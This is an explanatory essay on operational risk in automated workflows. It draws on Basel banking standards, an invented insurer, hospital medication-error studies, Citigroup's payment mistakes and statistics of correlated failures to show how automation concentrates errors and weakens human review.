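# Operational risk in automated workflows and the human capacity to catch failures

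## What is operational risk, and what changes when work is automated?

Every organisation faces operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a clerk paying an invoice twice, a cashier stealing, a server failing on payday and a flood in the records room. Automation changes this risk by transferring steps in a task from people to machines. A few systems then repeat the same mistakes across every case, where many people used to make their own small ones. Fewer staff remain to notice mistakes, and they get less practice at it.

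Banks have the most developed vocabulary for operational risk because regulators require them to hold capital against operational losses. The usual definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee of central banks and bank supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into rules. *Definitions and application*, a chapter of those standards, counts legal risk as operational risk, including fines and private settlements. It excludes strategic risk (such as a bad business plan) and reputational risk.

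A bank takes on the risk of lending deliberately, to earn interest, whereas operational risk mostly arises from the daily running of the business. The Committee made this point in *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* (2003; Spanish edition, *Buenas prácticas para la gestión y supervisión del riesgo operativo*, 2003). Banks had long relied on auditors and on controls within each line of business to handle operational risk, but the idea of managing it as its own field, alongside credit risk and market risk, was fairly new in 2003.

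### The seven types of loss

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the chapter on calculating the capital, sorts operational losses into seven types.

| Loss type | Example |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | A trader deliberately records a false value for a position |
| External fraud | A stranger cashes a forged cheque |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | An employee wins compensation for an injury at work |
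| Clients, products and business practices | An adviser sells a customer an unsuitable investment |
| Damage to physical assets | An earthquake wrecks a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault takes a payment service offline |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk types a wrong figure into a customer's account |

The Committee's seven types of operational loss do not include a separate one for automation. In its more detailed list, "Model / system misoperation" is in the last type, with data entry errors. "Model errors" count as product flaws, under clients, products and business practices, and software breakdowns count as system failures. A pricing model that overcharges customers for a year could plausibly go under any of these three types, so anyone who wants to know what automation costs has to search several types. Large US banks report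 their losses to the Federal Reserve under the same seven types. McLemore and Mihov (2025) used those reports in *AI and Operational Losses* to study banks that invest in AI. They reasoned that AI could reduce losses by removing human slips and spotting fraud, or increase them by making systematic mistakes that fewer people are there to notice.

The reporting threshold also skews loss data. A loss enters the capital calculation only if it reaches €20,000, and national supervisors may raise that to €100,000 for larger banks. Suppose 500 clerks each make one €200 mistake. The bank loses €100,000, but none of it appears in its loss data. If one faulty program makes the same 500 mistakes and the bank groups them under their common cause, the data include a €100,000 event, although the bank has lost the same amount. Loss data therefore capture machine failures better than everyday human errors,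 which can bias comparisons between the two.

### What the Basel Committee said about automation

The 2003 guidance opened with a list of trends that were changing banks' risks, starting with automation and including electronic commerce, large mergers and outsourcing. The Committee warned that, without proper controls, more highly automated technology could transform risks "from manual processing errors to system failure risks", because banks would rely more on globally integrated systems.

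The claim concerns the kind of loss, and the Committee did not estimate whether total losses would rise or fall. It was a supervisor's judgement, and the document gave no data to support it. The Committee has since replaced the guidance. The current version, the Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), says that "automated processes are less prone to error than manual processes", then adds that they introduce risks which banks must address through technology governance. These statements are consistent, because a machine can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaced and still make them in a worse pattern.

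The causes of "system failures" have become clearer since 2003. The Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026) drew on a survey of supervisors about technology incidents at banks between 2022 and 2024, excluding deliberate attacks. Supervisors in eight jurisdictions named gaps in change control among the most frequent root causes, meaning that someone altered a system or its settings without proper authorisation, review or rigour. Seven named weak design, development or testing, six named overloaded systems, and six named failures at outside suppliers. The ranking is rough because it counts supervisors rather than incidents, and countries differ in which incidents banks must report. Still, the two leading causes are mistakes by people who build or alter the system, not by people who handle cases. One bank told the Committee that it made more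 than 5 million technology changes in 2025 while greatly reducing the share that failed.

### An insurer with 250 clerks

This example uses an invented insurer and made-up figures. The insurer handles 10,000 claims in an eight-hour day. Handling a claim is a workflow, a repeated sequence of steps that turns an input into a decision or action. Someone registers the claim, checks that the policy was in force, compares the damage with what the policy covers, sets an amount, and pays or refuses the claim.

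Before automation, 250 clerks each handle 40 claims a day, spending 12 minutes on each claim. The error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong, is 1%, so the insurer makes about 100 wrong decisions a day. It pays too much, pays too little, or turns down a customer it should have paid. Each clerk makes an average of two mistakes in a five-day week.

A control is any step that prevents an error or finds it before it does much harm. The Basel Committee's traditional examples include segregation of duties, under which, for instance, the clerk who approves a payment cannot also send it; dual control, where two people must act together; and reconciliation, the regular comparison of one set of records with another. The Committee also lists having enough trained staff and requiring employees to stay away from their duties for at least two weeks in a row. During that absence, a colleague has to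 take over the work and may find what the absent person got wrong or hid. Most of these controls involve a second person checking what the first one did.

An escaped error is one that passes every control and takes effect. If an insurer's clerk enters a payment as £5,000 instead of £500 and a colleague stops it, the insurer has had an error but no loss. If the £5,000 reaches the customer's account, the error has escaped, and the insurer has to ask for the money back or write it off.

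### Where the person stands

"Automated" covers quite different arrangements, and the difference that matters most for risk is what a person still does.

Fixed-rule software follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. The insurer's software might pay a claim if the policy was in force, the claim is under £500 and the customer has made no other claim this year. People handle the claims that the rules cannot settle, but nobody looks at the ordinary ones. The rules treat identical claims identically, which makes them easy to test, but a mistake in a rule affects every claim it applies to.

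A model that makes recommendations has learned patterns from past cases. It might estimate a 92% chance that a claim is valid and suggest a payment, which a clerk then accepts or changes. A person therefore reviews every claim before the model's output takes effect. How well this safeguard works in practice depends on whether the clerk has the time and inclination to disagree, since people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

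An AI agent carries out several steps on its own, using tools that change files, records or accounts. It could read the customer's letter, look up the policy, write to ask for a missing receipt and send the payment. People set its permissions beforehand, read some of its work and can stop it. Because each step builds on the one before, an early mistake affects later steps. For example, misreading a date can lead the agent to use the wrong policy year and then write a refusal letter that looks normal.

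A system's technology does not determine how much authority it has. An AI agent may need a signature before each payment, while a crude rule from the 1990s may pay thousands of people with nobody watching. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) therefore grades automation by what people can still do. It scores decision authority at 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. It also scores how hard the system is to override and how slowly people detect a failure, then takes the highest of the three scores as the level of automation. On that scale, a workflow in which a clerk signs every decision still counts as highly automated if nobody would notice for weeks that the decisions were wrong, a problem that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide. Taking the highest score is strict, and the paper accepts that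 an average might suit some cases better.

### The same insurer with ten reviewers

The insurer now hands the whole workflow to one AI system, which decides every claim. The ten remaining reviewers each read 160 decided claims a day, for a total of 1,600, or 16% of all claims. The example keeps the error rate at 1%. A real system might do better or worse, but holding the rate constant isolates the effect of rearranging the work.

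About 100 decisions a day are still wrong. If the reviewers pick claims at random, they see about 16 of these on an average day, and the other 84 go unreviewed. The time people spend on claims has fallen by 96%, from 120,000 minutes a day to 4,800. Each reviewer has three minutes for a claim that used to take a clerk twelve.

The insurer's review capacity, the number of outputs its staff can check properly in a given time, depends on whether three minutes is enough for a proper check. Checking may well be quicker than deciding, since the reviewer starts from a finished answer. But if a proper check meant redoing the clerk's work, the ten reviewers could manage only 400 claims a day, and the 16% would be the share of claims opened rather than properly checked. Even at three minutes each, reading every claim would take 63 reviewers.

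Srivastava and Sah offer a way to write down what has changed. They split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, here 1%. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average size of the loss when harm occurs. Suppose the insurer's reviewers see their claims before any money is paid and catch every error they read. P(H | F, A) is then 0.84, because they never see 84 of every 100 errors. It is higher if the reviewers are tired or hurried. Much of the effort in building AI systems goes into reducing P(F), but halving P(H | F, A) would reduce the expected loss by just as much as halving P(F).

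The formula assumes that the failure rate does not depend on how much the organisation automates. Srivastava and Sah give two reasons why this may not hold. Organisations may test a system harder when no person will be there to catch its mistakes, and a system that handles more cases will receive more unusual ones. The formula also yields only an average. It gives the same answer for 100 unrelated mistakes every day and for 3,000 identical mistakes on one day a month, although the second could do far more damage.

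How bad that one day gets depends on detection time, the time from the first wrong output to the moment someone notices the fault. The Basel Committee requires banks to record similar information for each loss event, namely the date it began, "where available", and the date the bank became aware of it. The qualifier is reasonable because a bank that finds a fault often cannot tell when it started. Dates are also a coarse measure for automated work. The insurer's system decides 1,250 claims an hour. If a fault begins at nine in the morning and a reviewer spots it at three in the afternoon, the system has processed 7,500 claims in between, but the two recorded dates are the same.

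## Why did manual work absorb so many errors?

The insurer's 250 clerks got about 100 claims wrong every day, but few of those mistakes could have seriously harmed the company. Colleagues would have noticed some before any money went out, and most of the others would have cost a few hundred pounds each. Five features of manual work plausibly explain this. The most detailed evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have followed individual mistakes until they reached a patient or a colleague caught them.

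### Different people make different mistakes

Suppose the insurer's home policy is ambiguous about burst pipes. Some clerks will read the clause one way and some the other, so customers with similar claims will get different answers. Sooner or later a customer will complain, or a supervisor will compare two files and see that they cannot both be right. If all 250 clerks misread the clause in the same way, their decisions would be consistent, and no discrepancy would prompt anyone to check.

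People vary less than this example implies, though. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argued that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns because the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is doing the work. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, found much the same in two Boston hospitals. They traced 98 of 334 medication errors to staff, particularly doctors, not knowing enough about the drugs. For example, doctors ordered too much haloperidol, an antipsychotic, for elderly patients. The researchers found nobody who repeatedly made egregious errors. Having many people do the work gives little protection when they all have the same gap in their training.

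### Slow work gives people time

A clerk who misunderstands a rule can get at most 40 claims wrong in a day. The other 249 clerks are unaffected unless they share the misunderstanding.

Slow work also leaves time to catch a mistake before it takes effect. In the Boston hospitals, a secretary copied the doctor's order, a pharmacist dispensed the drug and a nurse gave it, and any of them could have stopped a wrong order. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake. In 2024, a Citigroup employee entered a wildly wrong amount, and nobody noticed before the bank processed it the next morning.

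### Hand-offs supply a second reader

Leape and colleagues measured how often the next person in line catches a mistake. Their study covered adult patients, except maternity patients, on 11 wards from February to July 1993. Trained nurses visited each ward at least once a day, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. An interviewer from the same profession then questioned the people involved, promising that nobody would face discipline for what they said. The study counted only errors that injured a patient or could have.

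| Stage | Errors | Caught in time | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy and verify the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Of the errors that staff caught, nurses caught 86% and pharmacists 12%. Nurses caught 55 of the 63 ordering errors that were stopped. They were well placed to do this because they had to understand an order before carrying it out, and they had the patient in front of them. Nobody checked the nurse's own work at the bedside, which is probably why staff caught so few errors there. The difference was largest for wrong doses. Staff caught 35 of the 50 that doctors ordered, but only 2 of the 34 that arose when nurses gave the drug.

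Hand-offs also cause errors. The copying step produced 40, mostly slips such as misprints, and staff caught only 13. The ward secretaries who copied the orders had no medical training and often could not read the doctors' handwriting. They were formally a second check on the orders, but they had little chance of recognising a dangerous dose.

### Workers know things that no manual records

A clerk who has handled one town's claims for ten years may know that a certain street is on a hill and doubt a claim for flood damage there, even though the insurer's manual has no rule about that street. This kind of knowledge also helps people fix problems after they occur, which researchers have studied in heart surgery.

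De Leval (2000), in *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, analysed 243 arterial switch operations by 21 surgeons. The operation treats babies whose two main heart arteries are the wrong way round. A researcher watched each operation and wrote a report, from which the study team identified major failures, which were potentially life-threatening, and minor failures, which would not be expected to matter alone. 6.6% of the babies died. Major failures were closely associated with death, even after adjusting for differences between patients. The risk of death was much lower when the surgical team compensated appropriately (P = .003, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about three times in a thousand). This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect that teams that recover well from failures also operate well.

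The total number of minor failures was also closely associated with death. In a review of this research, *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, Bhat (2016) explains that teams usually do not notice minor failures and so do not try to compensate for them. In a later study covered by the same review, however, Paul Barach's team observed 102 children's heart operations, with an average of 1.2 major and 15.3 minor adverse events in each, and found that staff compensated for about 90% of both kinds. The two studies probably defined "minor" differently. In both, though, more major events were associated with worse outcomes, so recovery reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

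Unwritten knowledge is available only when the person who holds it is there, and job cuts make that person's absence permanent. In Boston, missing information about the patient was the second most common immediate cause of error, accounting for 48 of the 334 errors. For instance, a doctor covering for a colleague from elsewhere in the hospital often could not easily find out which drugs a patient had recently received.

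### Anyone can stop and ask

A clerk with an odd claim can put it aside, ask a colleague or call the customer, even if nobody foresaw the problem. Fixed-rule software pauses only where a programmer has written an instruction to pause.

Asking can be hard in practice. Leape and colleagues found that nurses and pharmacists sometimes could not work out which doctor had written a doubtful order, or could not reach that doctor. Some who questioned an order were rebuffed, and many did not know the procedure for taking a disagreement further or did not think it worked. Nurses who mostly worked alone sometimes failed to ask for help. They attributed only 17 errors to poor communication between departments and 4 to unresolved disagreements, but these figures may be too low because unasked questions leave little trace.

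### Reason's layers of defence

Reason's "Swiss cheese" model is the best-known account of how such protections combine. An organisation has several layers of defence, such as alarms, trained staff and written procedures. Each layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, which open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in every layer briefly line up and a hazard passes through. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that Reason took about ten years to develop the model, with direct influence from the researcher John Wreathall.

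The protection depends on the layers failing independently, meaning that a miss by the first checker makes a miss by the second no more likely. Take a catch rate of 90%, the catch rate being the share of wrong outputs that a checker recognises among those the checker reads. Each checker misses a share m = 0.1. If two checkers err independently, the share of errors that both miss is

m × m = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

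Of the insurer's 100 daily errors, one would escape. But if the checkers' misses have a correlation of ρ, the share becomes

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With ρ = 0.5 this comes to 0.055, so five or six errors escape each day. With ρ = 1 the second checker misses exactly what the first missed, so ten escape, as many as with one checker. The insurer pays for two checkers in all three cases.

In practice, checkers often miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to see and checkers often work from the same information. Leape and colleagues described one of the Boston hospitals, where as many as six people could record a patient's drug allergy, and doctors, pharmacists and nurses all had to check for one. But the pharmacists knew only about allergies written on the orders, so when someone failed to copy an allergy there, the pharmacists' check failed too. Sometimes a doctor ordered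 a drug directly beneath a note that the patient was allergic to it. About a third of the orders for drugs to which patients were allergic got past everyone.

Reason's theory, as Bhat summarises it, distinguishes active failures, which front-line staff make, from latent failures, which come from managers, regulators and others far from the work. A latent failure can open holes in several layers of defence at once. If a hospital has too few nurses, for example, the nurse who prepares a drug and the nurse who checks it may both be in a hurry.

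### Two mistaken payments at Citigroup

An error at Citigroup shows how much catching a mistake depends on what the checker looks at. In April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments to an account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee did not delete the zeros as required, and a second person assigned to check the entry missed the error too.

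A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment, and the bank reversed it several hours later. This employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, whereas the second person had been checking the transaction. Missing an error in an entry does not make a mismatch in the balances harder to see. The size of the error must also have helped, since $81 trillion was more than 1.5 times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500, according to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025). If the first employee had entered $2,800, the error might not have been noticeable in the balances.

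According to *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025), Citigroup said that a payment of that size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving the bank. It also cited the episode as a reason to keep eliminating manual processes. That is partly fair, because a person did make the mistake, but the employee was typing by hand only because the normal system had failed, and the screen's design made the error more likely.

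In the earlier case, Citigroup did send the money. It was the agent on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing payments from the borrower to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send $7.8 million in interest and instead sent about $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the bank's loan software released any payment entered as an outgoing wire transfer unless staff overrode that default, which they did not properly do for the loan principal. Three people reviewed the transfer under the bank's "six-eye" procedure, and all three approved it.

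Three reviewers who misunderstand the same software setting are little more likely than one to catch the resulting error. The amounts Citigroup sent also matched what Revlon owed each lender to the penny, so the mistaken payments looked like an early repayment of the loan. Citigroup did not discover the error until the next day.

The bank took more than two years to get the money back. In February 2021 a court ruled that some of the lenders could keep about $500 million, but an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022 (The National Law Review, *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, 2022). The bank settled with the ten remaining lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020). A US regulator also fined it $400 million.

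Citigroup had 10 "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that the Financial Times saw. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Former regulators and risk managers told the paper that near misses of this size were unusual among US banks. Banks do not have to report them, so there are no comprehensive public figures to test that view.

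### How many errors got through anyway

The US government measures errors unusually carefully in its food-benefit programme, SNAP, where the work still depends heavily on people. Caseworkers decide who qualifies and for how much, based on income, rent and other circumstances. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how every state draws a random sample of households each month, and how auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information. The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits, so the two do not cancel out. Small discrepancies, up to $56 in the 2024 fiscal year, do not count.

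These are escaped errors, since the payments had already gone out. From October 2027, any state with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of its benefit costs, starting at 5% of the total. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, so they must find it hard to get below 6%. Rates rose sharply just after the pandemic and generally remain higher than before it. The measure includes mistakes that no caseworker could have seen in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, so it reflects the whole process more than the accuracy of caseworkers.

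States can have a second, experienced worker check a case before the money goes out. One state projected that checking selected cases this way would lower its error rate by about a quarter. Its reviewers needed less than five minutes per case to check only income, but states do not have enough staff to check everything in every case.

Hospital errors were also common in the Boston study. Its companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), covered 4,031 admissions, and its figures imply about seven incidents per 100 admissions in which an error injured a patient or could have done so.

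Evidence on how well second checks work in hospitals is weak, and the published figures range from nearly all errors caught to none. *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* found that staff intercepted 329 of 341 faulty prescriptions, or 96%. In *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs*, another study of cancer treatment, 25 of 60 errors began when a doctor prescribed a drug or copied out the order, and all 25 reached the patient. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* found that staff on psychiatric wards in Japan intercepted only 23 of the 186 errors that could have caused an injury but did not.

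Much of this spread probably comes from how errors get into the data. A pharmacy that logs the mistakes it stops will have an excellent record, because the mistakes it misses rarely reach the log. Data from errors investigated afterwards will include more that reached patients. Researchers would have to compare similar wards with and without a second check to know how many errors it removes, and these figures do not come from such a comparison.

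### Which protections were real

Some of the errors that manual work seemed to absorb were harmless only by luck. Of the 334 errors in the Boston study, staff caught 91 and another 87 injured a patient. The remaining 156, almost half, got past everyone but caused no injury, because of chance and the body's tolerance for a wrong dose. A hospital that counted only injuries would credit its checks with stopping all 247 errors that did not injure a patient.

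Businesses can also mistake an undetected error for one that somebody dealt with. If a clerk overpays a claim by £20, the customer may keep the money and the insurer may never find out about the loss.

Extra signatures seem to be the most overrated protection, since both Citigroup errors had the approvals they needed. Hand-offs did absorb errors when the next person had to use the result and knew enough to doubt it, as the Boston nurses did, and also had the authority to stop the work. Unwritten knowledge helped too, as long as the person who had it was present. Variety among workers protected against personal slips but much less against gaps in shared training. The slow pace of manual work caught no errors, but it limited how many one person could make in a day, without anyone having to notice a problem or design the pace as a control.

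## How does automation turn many small errors into a few large ones?

The insurer's AI system and the clerks it replaced both average 100 wrong decisions a day, but they can expose the insurer to very different losses, depending on whether the errors happen separately or together.

### Separate errors

Suppose each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a mistake on one claim makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. If N is the number of decisions and p the chance of an error, the average number of errors a day is

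N × p = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

The variance, which measures how widely the daily count spreads around that average, is

N × p × (1 − p) = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, just under 10. On about 95 days in 100, the insurer would make between 80 and 120 errors, and it would make 150 in a day less than once in a thousand years. The insurer can treat losses this steady as an ordinary running cost and build them into its prices.

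### Slightly linked errors

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that every decision on a given day is right or wrong together. The average does not change, but the variance becomes

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r = 0.01, one wrong decision raises the chance that any other decision that day is wrong from 1% to about 2%. Nobody reading files would notice such a weak correlation. Yet it makes the last bracket about 101, which raises the variance to about 10,000 and the standard deviation to about 100, ten times its earlier value.

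The effect is large because there are so many pairs of decisions. The 10,000 decisions form almost 100 million pairs, counting each pair in both directions. Each pair adds only 0.000099 to the variance, but together they add about 9,900. Statisticians call the last bracket the design effect. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect*, a statistics tutorial, describes it as a penalty for collecting data in clusters, since people in the same cluster tend to be alike and each extra person adds less information. At the insurer, each day's decisions form a cluster. Dividing 10,000 by 101 gives 99, so a day of these linked decisions provides about as much information on the system's long-run error rate as 99 independent ones.

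A standard deviation as large as the average also rules out a bell curve, because no day can have fewer than zero errors. Most days have to be better than average and a few much worse. In a beta-binomial model, a common choice for data like these, the error rate varies from day to day. The median day would have about 70 errors, and one day in 200 would have more than about 530.

### A system that usually beats the clerks

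Consider a different system, which gets 0.5% of claims wrong on ordinary days. On one day in 200, something breaks and every decision is wrong. Its average is

(199 × 50 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 200 = 99.75 errors a day

| | Average errors a day | Standard deviation | Middle day | Worst day in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 10 | 100 | about 126 |
| Correlation of 0.01 | 100 | 100 | about 70 | about 530 |
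| Rare total failure | 100 | about 700 | 50 | 10,000 |

On 199 days out of 200, this system makes half as many mistakes as the clerks did, but half of all its errors happen on the remaining day. If each error costs £200, the insurer loses £10,000 on an ordinary day and £2 million on the bad day. The bad day also leaves the insurer with 10,000 angry customers, and the ten reviewers would need 25 working days to redo their claims at the clerks' old pace of 12 minutes each.

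The errors in this system are independent on every ordinary day, so it may seem odd to call them correlated. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, set out the standard formula for how a shared cause links failures. Their subject is groups of AI reviewers that vote on an action, but the formula applies to any set of decisions:

Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) = E[Cov(Fᵢ, Fⱼ | Z)] + Cov(E[Fᵢ | Z], E[Fⱼ | Z])

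Cov stands for covariance, which is correlation before rescaling, and E for an average. Fᵢ is 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Z is 1 if the shared fault is active that day. The first term is the covariance that remains once you know whether the fault is active, and here it is zero. The second is the covariance that the fault creates by raising every decision's chance of error at once. It comes to 0.005 × 0.995 × 0.995², or about 0.0049. Dividing by p × (1 − p) gives a correlation of about 0.5, even though the fault is active on only 0.5% of days.

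### Why averages and pilots miss the bad day

Before handing over all its claims, the insurer would probably run a pilot. Suppose the pilot lasts 20 working days and experts recheck all 200,000 decisions, which is more checking than most organisations could afford. There is a 90% chance that the pilot does not include the bad day. The experts would then measure an error rate of 0.5%, with a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points, and conclude that the system is twice as accurate as the clerks. If the pilot does include the bad day, they would measure about 5.5% and probably cancel the project. Neither result is close to the true long-run rate of 1%.

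Processing more claims per day would not help, because the chance of seeing a bad day depends on the number of days. The pilot would have to last about 600 working days, or more than two years, to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad day. Even that assumes the fault could occur during the pilot. A password that expires after a year, or a system change made after launch, cannot cause a failure in a pilot that ends before then.

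Laboratory tests of AI agents have a similar weakness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

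One of their measures, consistency, also shows why reliability in their sense does not remove the insurer's problem. If an agent succeeds on a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2s − 1)². The agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency helps because consistent failures are easier to reproduce and fix, but a perfectly consistent agent that mishandles one type of claim will mishandle every claim of that type.

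### What makes outputs fail together

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that makes many outputs wrong at the same time. Within an organisation, the cause can be anything that many decisions share. This table lists five examples from the invented insurer, with a plausible fault for each.

| Shared part | Plausible fault | Claims that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | After an upgrade, the system rejects claims with a missing receipt, where it used to ask the customer for one | Valid claims without a receipt |
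| Prompt (the written instructions that the model receives with every claim) | Someone adds a line asking for shorter letters, and the letters no longer mention the right to appeal | All refusals |
| Data feed | The nightly file of policy renewals stops arriving, so renewed policies look expired | Claims from customers who renewed after that date |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | The system loses access to the policy database, and its searches come back empty, as if nobody had a policy | All valid claims |
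| Shared rule | Someone enters the limit for water damage as £500 instead of £5,000 | Water claims above £500 |

Some of these parts may come from outside suppliers that serve many organisations. Only the credentials fault comes close to making every decision wrong, and even then the claims that deserved refusal would be decided correctly. The worked case of 10,000 errors is therefore an upper limit. A fault that refuses every customer is likely to cause an outcry within hours, while one that underpays a few hundred could plausibly last for months.

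Real faults tend to be partial too. The US credit bureau Equifax (2022) disclosed that a coding fault on an old server had miscalculated some credit scores between March 17 and April 6, 2022. It said most scores had not changed and fewer than 300,000 consumers had seen a shift of 25 points or more. The errors could be much more concentrated at a single lender. One big bank reported that 18% of its applicants had received wrong scores, which were off by an average of 8 points, according to a letter to Equifax from Senator Warren's office. A lender's rules could have worked perfectly on these scores and still produced wrong decisions. A score that is off by 8 points looks like any other, and Equifax reportedly began to warn lenders only in May.

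Changes to settings and prompts caused a similar problem at the AI company Anthropic in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long delays made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
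- On March 26 it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the prompt limiting the length of the model's messages. Multiple weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20.

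Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but uneven decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell apart from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The March 26 bug had passed automated tests and several code reviews by both people and machines. This is the company's own account, but it has little reason to exaggerate how much its checks missed. Failures in the infrastructure that runs a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse answers between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs.

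A fault that affects many cases may look like a problem with just one. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (a 2026 taxonomy) found that faults from an early step in an agent's work can surface only at a later step. At the insurer, a broken data feed might first show up as a strange refusal letter, and a reviewer who corrected the letter would leave the feed broken. Some faults are silent failures, meaning they produce wrong output that raises no alarm because it looks normal. *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management* (2026) describes one in a research workflow where an AI system fixed failures by itself and people reviewed the changes only afterwards. One script read its data from a folder whose name did not match the one another step had written. The mistake came to light only when ten independent reviewers compared the code with its specification, after the researchers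 had reported their results.

Separate tools can also fail from a shared cause. He and Yu give the example of two reviewers who use different software interfaces. If both interfaces draw on the same database, one fault there is enough to mislead both reviewers. Replacing one model with three from different companies would not help if all three read the same corrupted data. He and Yu's proofs depend on how completely someone has mapped the connections, and they tested the idea in simulations, not in working organisations.

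Unlike fixed-rule software, AI models can give different answers to the same question, but those answers can still share a mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined sets of programs that large language models (LLMs) wrote for the same problem. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures occurred because the programs relied on a general rule of thumb instead of working through the structure of the input. The researchers inspected only a few problems by hand, so this does not establish how common the pattern is. If it carries over to claims handling, refusal letters could differ in wording and detail while resting on the same misreading of a policy, which would make the shared cause harder to spot.

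### The Bayesian framework

Srivastava and Sah's formula multiplies the chance of failure, the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the average size of the harm. Its main purpose is to separate the quality of the system from the quality of the controls around it.

They make the middle factor measurable by proving that it equals the chance that someone or something acts on a failed output. An organisation can influence that chance directly, for example by making the system quicker to switch off. The proof assumes that a wrong output always causes harm once it takes effect, which is often too pessimistic. For example, most of the medication errors that were not caught in the Boston hospitals injured nobody.

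In one worked example, a lender uses AI to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000.

| | Highly automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a month | 30 | 30 |
| Share that cause harm | 85% | 15% |
| Harmful failures a month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss a month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

If the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender saves $950,000 after paying for it. Srivastava and Sah chose all these figures for illustration. Review would pay for itself if it raised the share of failures stopped from 15% to about 22%, so the conclusion does not depend much on how good the reviewers are. It does depend heavily on the cost of each failure, because below roughly $4,800 per harmful failure the same review would cost more than it saved. The example is therefore of little use to an insurer whose typical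 mistake costs £200.

The formula yields only an average, so it gives the same expected loss, £2 per claim, for all three of the insurer's cases if every error takes effect and costs £200. One remedy is to apply it to faults instead of decisions and count the harm across every claim a fault affects. Srivastava and Sah make this change without comment for the trading firm Knight Capital, where they calculate the chance of failure per software release. They base their figure of 98% on one disaster, which is not enough to estimate how often releases fail.

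In the formula, automation raises losses only by letting more failures through. In the paper's discussion of AI agents, mistakes may also build up over several actions before anyone notices, making each failure larger. For faults that hit many claims at once, this second effect could easily matter more.

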